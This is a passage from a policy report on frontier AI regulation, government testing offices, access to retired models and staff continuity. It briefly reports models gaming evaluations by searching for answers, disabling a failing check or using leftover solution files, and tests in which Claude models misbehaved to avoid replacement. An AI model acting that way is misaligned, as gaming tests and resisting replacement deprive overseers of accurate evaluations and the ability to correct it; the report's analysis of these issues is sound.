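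New York narrowed its law before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. Unlike California's law, the amended version also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, so the reports have a specialist reader.

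California is moving from disclosure towards outside checks. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that go much further, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Under these, the state would set baseline standards, companies would undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and officials could order an emergency shutdown. Rob Reich, one of the experts behind the recommendations, was a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, so some federal experience has already reached the state.

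Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The signed laws will stay in force, but the recommendations came from an executive order, and their fate depends on the next governor and the legislature. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Federal attempts to override state law

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 the White House tried to restrict those laws without Congress, through Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and that it cut states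 with "onerous" ones off from some federal broadband money. By June 2026 this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already displace some state AI laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

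Political pressure can stop a state bill before it becomes law, without any legal authority to override it. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

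Congress came closest to real pre-emption in June with the Great American AI Act. The draft would have blocked state laws on how developers build models, and the block would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal version (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful overall.

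Under a single federal rule, every developer covered would answer the same questions, which was the main advantage of Biden's reporting duty. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a frontier developer left out companies with revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws put at least some duties on smaller ones. The timing matters even more, because if pre-emption began at once and the federal duties a year or two later, the state reports would stop before the federal ones started.

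That danger has receded for now. In November Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had co-written the draft, proposed a successor bill with a federal "floor", which would override only weaker state laws. A dispute over whether a state's reporting rules are more protective than the federal law could still keep them in court for years.

### Who would test under the three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI as of 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and the FRONTIER Act is Trahan's. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would pre-empt stronger state laws.

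| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER, as revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who would test | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | Model meets government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who would hold the detailed results first | The government | The verifiers and the developer | The verifiers and the developer |
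| Republican sponsors | One | None | None so far |

The third row is an inference from who does the testing. Under SAFE, the government would build its own record, including results from models that a company uses only internally. Officials could compare companies directly, but the record would depend on one department, and a later administration could close or neglect it. Under the other two bills, private organisations would do the testing, so a change of president would not remove the people who ran the tests. But their results would be scattered, and the regulator would know only what the law or its own rules required them to pass on.

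The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a useful safeguard that would have let states enforce the law even if the federal government chose not to. Incident reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them too. They could also seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

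Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and it would let the US office limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the UK institute's estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months held, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about 14 times longer in that time. The first official baseline would then describe models very different from those that prompted the law.

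The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but the compulsory tests that ought to inform such a decision would not be available for more than a year. Until then, the secretary would have to rely on voluntary testing, state reports and whatever the companies handed over. The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which may help to fill the gap, though no statute requires a future White House to maintain this instruction. A clause requiring developers to preserve their existing test results from the day of signature would be an easy improvement.

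The 18-month delay could also span a presidential election. If a president signed SAFE on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 January 2029, nineteen days before the next inauguration. If it were signed after 20 July 2027, a new administration would decide how to start the tests and might not want them.

### Laws without the staff to carry them out

These powers can achieve little without testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed compulsory assessment before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The institute adds that, with about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

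Passing a law that requires testing doesn't guarantee the money for it. The $100 million in the Great American AI Act was only an authorisation, which permits spending but leaves Congress to decide each year how much to provide. A later Congress could keep the duty in law but underfund the office that carries it out.

The effect of a testing law depends heavily on what happens when a test is unfinished. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make developers submit models to the NSA before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects companies from endless delay, but an administration could also make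 the law ineffective by assigning too few people to the reviews. If release were blocked until the test was finished, understaffing would delay developers, giving them a strong reason to lobby for more testers.

### What lapses in January 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. FRONTIER has been in a House committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven other AI bills, which carry most of the Great American AI Act, cleared the House science committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the package with Trahan, hoped for a combined vote in December. Ted Lieu, an incoming Democratic leader, wants his bill on emergency shutdowns passed before the session ends, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

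Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again. The eleven bills lose their committee approval, while SAFE loses little because it is still a draft. No test results disappear, since none of these bills took effect, but the 18-month period in SAFE can't start until a new Congress has passed it.

The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to their 44. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority hold up a vote, so Democrats will need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, up to 31 more votes in the House.

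Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and dislikes anything that might slow it down. Democrats haven't agreed on a plan. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) finds no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law, and lawmakers still disagree about pre-emption. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that both parties have members who support compulsory rules for frontier developers, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. A federal testing duty is possible in 2027, but given the numbers in Congress, it will need either Trump's consent or a large Republican revolt.

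### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves of independence

A 1935 Supreme Court precedent once gave Congress another way to protect an agency, by making it a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for neglect or misconduct. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming either, and the dispute became *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says the Supreme Court's decision put new limits on agencies' independence, and predicts that neutral technical oversight by independent agencies will erode significantly as a result.

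An AI safety commission with members protected from dismissal is therefore a poor choice. But Congress can still set an agency's tasks and deadlines, require it to publish, and put duties on companies, and these requirements stay in force when the president replaces the director. The ruling changes little for SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, because their regulator would sit in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president could always dismiss. The president has no authority over state regulators, which is another reason to keep state laws in force under a federal floor.

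The Federation of American Scientists wants some independent auditing to take place outside government. Its proposed clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign the auditors so that no company could choose its own. The fees would make the work less dependent on annual votes in Congress. The opt-in is a weakness because a developer that disliked its auditor's findings could stop paying, unless another law made the audits compulsory.

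### Durable machinery in the wrong hands

A testing law that lasts will also serve governments its drafters would not have trusted. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, develops this objection for a related case, governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. To make such decisions defensible, officials translate broad legal principles into fixed criteria, repeatable checks and records. This creates a stable boundary between actions that pass review and those that raise concern. A later government with bad intentions can study that boundary and try different versions of a decision to learn which ones pass.

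In Peterson's model, lawmakers first set the safeguards. Institutions then choose how widely to use AI and how far to standardise the checks. Finally, a new executive takes over, and with some probability it is autocratic. Good records deter open abuse because they help overseers detect and reverse it. But once open abuse is no longer worthwhile, reforms that increase both auditing and standardisation can increase the danger, because they make abuse within the rules easier to learn. This result is theoretical and no measurements support it yet, and Peterson doesn't want governments to give up auditing or standards.

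The argument applies only partly to frontier testing. A testing body examines a few models from a few companies, so a strange decision is easier to notice than one among thousands of benefit claims. But officials could still abuse their power within the rules. A larger token budget improves results on long hacking tasks, so officials who wanted to stop one company's model could test it with 100 million tokens and a favoured rival's with 2.5 million. They could then apply the same threshold to both, and each test would look proper on its own.

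Avoiding legislation gives companies little protection, though. The administration acted against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 without a licensing statute, and Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing as in effect a formal version of what the White House already does. A statute at least gives a company criteria to hold the government to in court. SAFE's sponsors promise strong oversight and due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

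The objection is stronger against the power to block a model than against the duty to test one. A government that inherits honest test results can ignore or hide them, but it can't do much direct harm with them, apart from leaking trade secrets or details useful to attackers. The power to block releases lets it punish a company. Lawmakers who worry about their successors could therefore make testing compulsory and permanent but give the blocking power an expiry date, so that each new Congress has to decide whether to trust the current president with it. They could also require the same token budget and tools for every model in a given test, and require a record of the settings to be kept outside the executive branch, where a disfavoured company's lawyers could obtain it.

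## Access to models, including withdrawn ones

To repeat a test under identical settings, testers need access to the models. No US statute yet requires developers to give federal testers unreleased models, so the US office gets them by agreement, as the UK institute does. Testers may also need models that developers have withdrawn, because if an old test and a new one share no tasks, the only way to connect their results is to run some of the same models on both.

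### What a tester needs from a developer

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, so they can send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. White-box access lets evaluators see everything inside the model and train it further.

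Even black-box testing may need a special version of the model. If a public model doesn't produce an attack plan when asked, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. Developers can solve this by supplying a version that doesn't refuse and switching off the filters around it. An office that tested one year's models with safeguards off and the next year's with safeguards on could see hacking scores fall even though the models had become more capable.

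Evaluators' access to a model before release varies from none to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AISI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That can be enough if the test already exists. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, but the range had taken five months to build. Short access therefore favours a body that already has its tests and staff in place. A new office that inherited the same agreement without them might learn very little.

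Information about training data, safeguards and the developer's own results helps testers find blind spots. Testers also need someone at the company to answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison. Testers need permission to keep their results and pass them on, because otherwise a successor body could inherit the agreement without the findings.

The EU's code of practice promises "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a big jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information would suit cases where the decision to release depends on the test. If offices recorded the level next to each score, their successors would know which results came from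 tests with similar access.

### The American agreements and their revision

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US office in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after release, and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*) and, according to the Congressional Research Service, did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

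NIST presented the tests as building on Biden's executive order. The agreements remained in effect after the order ended, but they described a policy the new administration had rejected. The office renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

| | August 2024 memoranda | May 2026 agreements | Framework under the June 2026 order |
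| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Any that volunteer |
| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Main subject | Capabilities and safety risks | National security risks and international competition | Hacking ability |
| Other bodies involved | UK institute | Other US agencies | NSA, CISA and the Treasury |

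Tom's Hardware counts these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, which leaves out Meta. Meta signed a joint commitment at the White House in September that includes independent audits, but it is only "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Revising an agreement can change the evidence it produces. A test of whether models copy themselves fitted easily under "safety risks" in 2024, but under the 2026 terms a developer could reasonably ask what it had to do with national security. The 2026 announcement also doesn't mention the UK institute, which in 2024 was to help with feedback to the companies.

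The office had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST's May announcement doesn't break that total down by developer, year or subject, so readers can't tell from it whether the renegotiation interrupted any evaluations. Neither announcement says who may keep the results if an agreement ends. Both promise access after a model's release, but a developer could interpret that access as ending when it retires the model.

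The June order, as published in the Federal Register, attaches confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements to access. These protect trade secrets, but a strict limit on use could stop an agency from comparing a 2026 result with a 2028 model's, or from sharing that result with the US office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September, so outsiders couldn't check the wording.

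### Britain's access depends on Washington

The UK institute's agreements with developers are voluntary too, and in September 2026 its access became uncertain even though the agreements had not changed. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The institute also had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States had received.

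A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy allowed quick British testing in the spring, when the institute published its results on Mythos six days after the announcement.

By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In November the institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption was short. But if the institute missed the usual early versions of September's models, it can get them only if the developers agree to supply them late. Narayan, the AI minister, told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reports.

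### What happens to retired models

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it promises that they will stay available through the API, which lets outside software, including a testing office's, use a model. The company did the same with o3 and GPT-4.5 that summer, according to its *Model release notes*. This access may not last, however. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* reports that OpenAI had announced no API changes for the February group "at the time".

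Anthropic also withdraws models from its API, after at least 60 days' notice, and lists the dates in *Model deprecations*. Counting from the dates in their names, the five 2025 Claude models it had retired by early December 2026 stayed available for 12 to 14 months. Claude Opus 3 and Claude Haiku 3, both from early 2024, stayed available for 22 and 25 months. Some cloud platforms that offer Claude set their own schedules, so a model may remain available longer there.

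These lifetimes are short compared with legislative timelines. A Claude model released on the day the president signed the SAFE AI Act could be withdrawn from the API four to six months before the act's 18-month delay ends.

Some models used in published government results may also be withdrawn soon. In July 2026 the US office compared a Chinese model's hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has said only that it won't retire Opus 4.6 before 5 February 2027. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed the UK institute's April range, which makes it a natural choice for linking results on that range to results on Zero Energy. Anthropic has listed it for retirement since June but has not given a date.

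A model that is still in service may not accept the old test settings either. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, from the latest version of its API. Its newer models already rejected any value except the default. Testers who ran older models at a low temperature can't run the new ones that way, so they would need to rerun the older models at the default for a fair comparison.

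### Promises to preserve weights

Developers can keep a model's weights after withdrawing it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all models it has publicly released or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wanted to protect research on past models, but it was also concerned about the models' possible welfare and about tests in which some Claude models misbehaved to avoid being replaced. Haggstrom reports in *On model weight preservation* that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but thought more was needed. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks OpenAI to publish a clear policy of its own.

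Anthropic's promise to keep models gives outsiders no right to run them. The company made an exception for Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its app and, by request, on the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Anthropic will grant requests liberally but does not commit the company to similar access for every model.

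The promise may also not cover the version that testers most need. If Anthropic trains a copy of a model not to refuse requests, purely for evaluation, that copy is not a public release and may not count as in significant internal use. The company could keep the public weights, as promised, and still be unable to repeat the original capability test. The promise is also only guaranteed to last as long as Anthropic exists, so a bankruptcy could end it while testers still need the model.

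### Why open-weight models are imperfect substitutes

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with the same settings ten years later, whatever happens to its developer. Testers also get white-box access without an agreement, so they can look inside the model and retrain it. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight model since GPT-2, in two sizes, but kept its most valuable technology closed.

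However, open models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, which matters most on hard tests. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the Zero Energy range, so OpenAI's 2025 open model would almost certainly fail too, and scores of zero can't link that range to an earlier one. Open models are more useful on tests with many tasks of varying difficulty. Even there, two models can get the same total score with different strengths, so replacing a retired closed model with an open one may shift the scale.

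Model weights are hardly a substitute for access to a company's service in safeguard evaluations. Those tests partly measure the filters and monitoring around the service, which don't come with the weights.

### Keeping old models testable

The easiest remedy is a successor clause in the access agreements. It would transfer the office's access and results to whichever body took over its work, and bind any company that bought the developer to the same terms. The clause could also list the exact versions the developer must keep. When the White House gave the cyber tests to security agencies in 2026, such a clause would have settled whether earlier results could move with the tests.

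But the clause is binding only if the agreement is. Developers have their own reasons to cooperate, and Anthropic renegotiated its agreement in 2026 even though the Pentagon had just designated it a supply-chain risk. A company that thought the next test would block a product launch, however, might not cooperate.

A statute would remove that choice. The Congressional Research Service mentions proposed legislation that would require evaluation of certain models before release, but a duty that ends at release won't help someone who needs the model three years later. Lawmakers could require developers to keep, for perhaps five years, every version that government testers used and the software needed to run it, and to run approved tests on request. Even the European Commission, which has the power to evaluate models itself, will be able to do little with an old model if the developer has deleted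 the weights.

The most ambitious remedy is to deposit a snapshot of each important model with a third party, which would run new tests on it for whatever body was in charge. This arrangement could survive both the developer's bankruptcy and a government's loss of interest. In the Federation of American Scientists' paper, Liu recommends federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres could plausibly hold and test the snapshots in their secure buildings, although Liu doesn't propose this.

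Developers have a serious security objection to deposits, since a company can't take back stolen weights. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and a vault holding several companies' models would be an even better target. Access without the weights carries risks too. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its token probabilities, and that a malicious tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

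For most purposes, testers don't need a copy of the model's weights. The developer can run the model on its own machines, give testers accounts that expire automatically, and log everything they do. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US office has been working with the non-profit OpenMined since March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

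A third party could hold a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights instead of the weights themselves. This short code would show years later whether the developer was running the same model, but it wouldn't help if the company had closed. The developer could deposit the full weights once openly available models had similar abilities, when a leak would do less harm.

Cost is a weaker objection. Anthropic explains that the expense and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with their number, which is a good reason not to offer every old model to millions of customers. But a commenter on Mowshowitz's *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* argues that running one occasionally would take negligible computing power, although getting old software to work might cost more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and at that price a dozen runs on Zero Energy would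 cost about $2,000.

Engineers' time would probably cost more than that, and Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may be short of people who know how to set up secure access. However, retesting an old model avoids one of the main drawbacks of longer tests on new ones, which is that they delay release.

Anthropic's 60 days' notice gives testers time to run a retiring model on every test they have ready, but not to build a range like Zero Energy. An office that plans a new range for 2027 would therefore do well to ask Anthropic, before February, to keep Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview available for it.

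## Staff knowledge and written test methods

Even if Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview stay available, an office that wants to repeat its 2026 tests on them will need to know how it ran those tests. Some of the details will be in its files, but many will be known only to the staff who did the work. Scholars of government use the term "institutional memory" for the knowledge an organisation has gained and can still use.

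### How organisations forget

Christopher Pollitt's *Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?* (2009) contrasts two kinds of public body. An old-fashioned ministry offers long careers, files its papers by fixed rules and seldom reorganises. A flexible modern agency relies on short contracts, temporary teams and frequent restructuring, and each of these causes it to lose some knowledge. AI testing offices look much more like the flexible agency. Ian Hogarth, who led the forerunner of the UK institute, called it a start-up inside government. That helped it hire researchers quickly, but researchers who come from industry can also return there quickly.

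In *Institutional Memory as Storytelling* (2020), Jack Corbett, Dennis Grube, Heather Lovell and Rodney Scott argue that memory consists of stories about what people tried and how it went, and that most of it is not in files. They follow policies on housing, energy, family violence and justice in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. In their account, the stories change as people retell them, and many people inside and outside government hold parts of them. If they are right, an office that loses its staff may be able to recover some of its memory from former colleagues.

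This applies only partly to AI testing. A new tester who heard about the router error in Zero Energy would know where to look for trouble, but nobody will remember the token budget of every run, so the figures have to be written down. Secrecy rules or agreements with developers may also prevent former staff from sharing what they know.

Alastair Stark and Brian Head point out in *Institutional amnesia and public policy* (2019) that forgetting can also be deliberate. A new government may not want to remember what its predecessor learned, and better record-keeping won't change that. Some forgetting is useful, because a team with no attachment to an old test will find it easier to drop if it stops working.

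### What testers know and rarely write down

Elicitation is partly a procedure and partly a skill. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, describes the procedure in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Testers first experiment by hand on a few questions, perhaps two to five. They then adjust their prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the score they report. Tuning on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common serious mistakes, because it can make a model look better than it is.

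The list of which questions went into which set is therefore part of the evidence. A new team that inherited an excellent prompt without that list couldn't tell which questions the prompt had been fitted to, so any score it reported for the old model might be too high.

But the procedure doesn't tell a tester what to try next when a model fails. The model may lack the ability, it may have misread the instructions or refused without saying so, or the service running it may be at fault. The International Network warns that a provider can serve a model in a degraded state, for example after compressing it to save computing power, and that average scores may not reveal this. It advises testers to read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs. A tester who has seen a fault before will usually recognise it sooner.

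Knowledge of how tests have failed is easily lost because there is little reason to publish it. Models have found ways to score well without doing the task, such as searching for the answers online, disabling a check they were failing, or finding solution files left in the test environment. An office that discovers this will change the test to prevent it. If the office saves only the final version, its successors won't know why the precaution is there and may remove it because it slows the test down.

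Biological and chemical tests depend on people with especially rare expertise. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) warns that the expertise needed to assess these dangers may be scarce and that some of the information is closely guarded. It also lists tacit knowledge, which people acquire through laboratory work, among the barriers to making weapons. Testers need some of the same knowledge to judge whether a model's advice would work.

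Developers' trust is probably the hardest of these things to hand over. An access agreement can require a company to answer questions, but it can't make an engineer mention a problem nobody has asked about. Nobody seems to have measured how much such relationships help a testing body, so their importance is plausible but unproven.

### How many officials leave after an election

Researchers have measured staff departures much better than forgetting. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis used personnel records covering millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four changes of president. They found that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, mostly at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. They also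 found some evidence that executives one level down stayed longer, perhaps in the hope of promotion. That would help a testing office, where the deputies are likely to know more about the tests than the director does.

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), by Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, points to a smaller effect. Using records from 1997 to 2019, it finds large partisan cycles among political appointees but none in the civil service as a whole. Both results can be true if elections mainly cause turnover among a small number of senior people. In normal times, then, most of the staff who know how to run a test would stay through a change of president.

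But departures in 2025 were unusually high at CISA, the cyber agency that Trump's June 2026 order gave a part in testing models' hacking skills. It lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of his second term, including virtually all of its senior officials, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Much of whatever they knew about testing software for weaknesses was gone before CISA was given its new role. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said the agency probably needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. By September some 250 prospective recruits were waiting for security clearance. CISA has since added more than 200 people, but a congressional hearing on 19 November heard that it was still nearly 1,000 below its January 2025 level, as MeriTalk's *White House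 Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports.

A loss on that scale hurts a small office more than a large one. If each member of staff has a one in three chance of leaving, independently of the others, a skill that only one person has stands a 33% chance of being lost. That falls to 11% if two people share the skill and about 4% if three do. The real risk for shared skills is higher because colleagues often leave together, after a buyout offer or a falling-out with the same boss. Even so, training a second person for each test removes most of the danger from any single departure.

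### Changing directors, continuing tests

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. That month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, most of them recent hires. The institute was little more than a year old, so much of its staff was at risk. The cuts that followed were smaller, but it is unclear how many of the institute's testers left.

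In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. It is reasonable to worry that a director may favour a former employer. However, few people outside the frontier companies have experience of testing the newest models and eliciting their capabilities, so a general rule against hiring from those companies would exclude many of the best candidates.

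Chris Fall, the successor, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and been a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. When Fall resigned in July, an official indicated that his appointment was always meant to be interim, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). If so, his departure was less surprising than it looked, but the office had then been without a settled leader since April. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Commerce Department said a permanent director could be named within weeks. In the meantime, NIST director Arvind Raman also took on the job. Four months later, the office still had no permanent head.

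The technical side was steadier. Transformer reported in July 2026 that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the office's head of AI safety. Christiano had joined in April 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first access agreements, and had stayed through the change of president and the change in the office's mission. His continued presence probably helps explain why the office could still compare a new Chinese model with older American ones that July, the month Fall resigned.

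The American case therefore suggests that a testing office can lose several directors and keep testing if its senior technical people remain. Directors may still matter, since a permanent one with good access to the White House might have given the office more influence in 2026. The continuity also depends heavily on a few individuals, any of whom could leave for a much better-paid job.

### How a method becomes a guideline or a standard

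A NIST guideline usually begins with staff writing down what they do. The agency publishes an initial public draft and invites comments, typically for a month or two. Staff revise the text, sometimes issue a second draft, and publish a final version that nobody outside government has to follow. One such draft, AI 800-2, covers benchmarks that a computer can run and mark. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's advice reflects the office's experience of testing frontier models with American AI organisations. The draft therefore records some of what the testers learned, and that record will remain after their jobs end. But the office didn't plan to publish the comments, so later readers may see that it changed its advice without seeing the objection that led to the change.

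International standards take longer because countries have to agree on them. At ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, experts from member countries write successive drafts and the national standards bodies vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years. No single government can withdraw a published standard, which is an advantage over a guideline from an office that the White House can reorganise.

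If the UK institute's doubling time of 4.7 months held for the three years ISO takes to write a standard, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about 200 times longer in that time. Any tasks listed in the first draft would be far too easy by the time the standard was published. A list of what testers should record would stay useful much longer.

The International Network has a good list of what evaluators should record. It includes full logs of what the model received and produced, and of how an AI grader marked the answers. It also includes the exact model and code versions, the company serving the model, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. The Network also recommends numbering each version of a test, with a new first digit for a significant redesign. With these records, someone in 2030 could work out whether two old scores came from the same test.

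The guide leaves out much of what frontier testers do. It covers automated tests in which a model answers questions, but not tests of safeguards or behaviour, or studies of how much a model helps people. It also excludes tests of AI agents that use tools over many steps, so Zero Energy falls outside it. It doesn't explain how to build a test or interpret the result. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including the initial draft of AI 800-2. It leaves open which steps an evaluator should keep if there isn't enough money for all of them. A small office would face that choice after a budget cut, probably without the people best placed to make it.

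Some of these gaps can't be filled yet. NIST's open questions include how to measure the uncertainty in a result and when one AI system can be trusted to grade another's answers. A binding standard that settled these questions too early could preserve a mistake for years.

### From AI 800-1 to SP 2400-801

The US office's guidance has now appeared under all three of its names.

| Document | Office's name at the time | Subject | Progress |
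| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 800-1 | AI Safety Institute | Managing the risk that people misuse a model | Drafts in summer 2024 and January 2025, no final version by December 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | CAISI | Automated benchmarks | Draft in January 2026, comments closed on 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | CAISI | Statistics for benchmark results | Published in 2026 |
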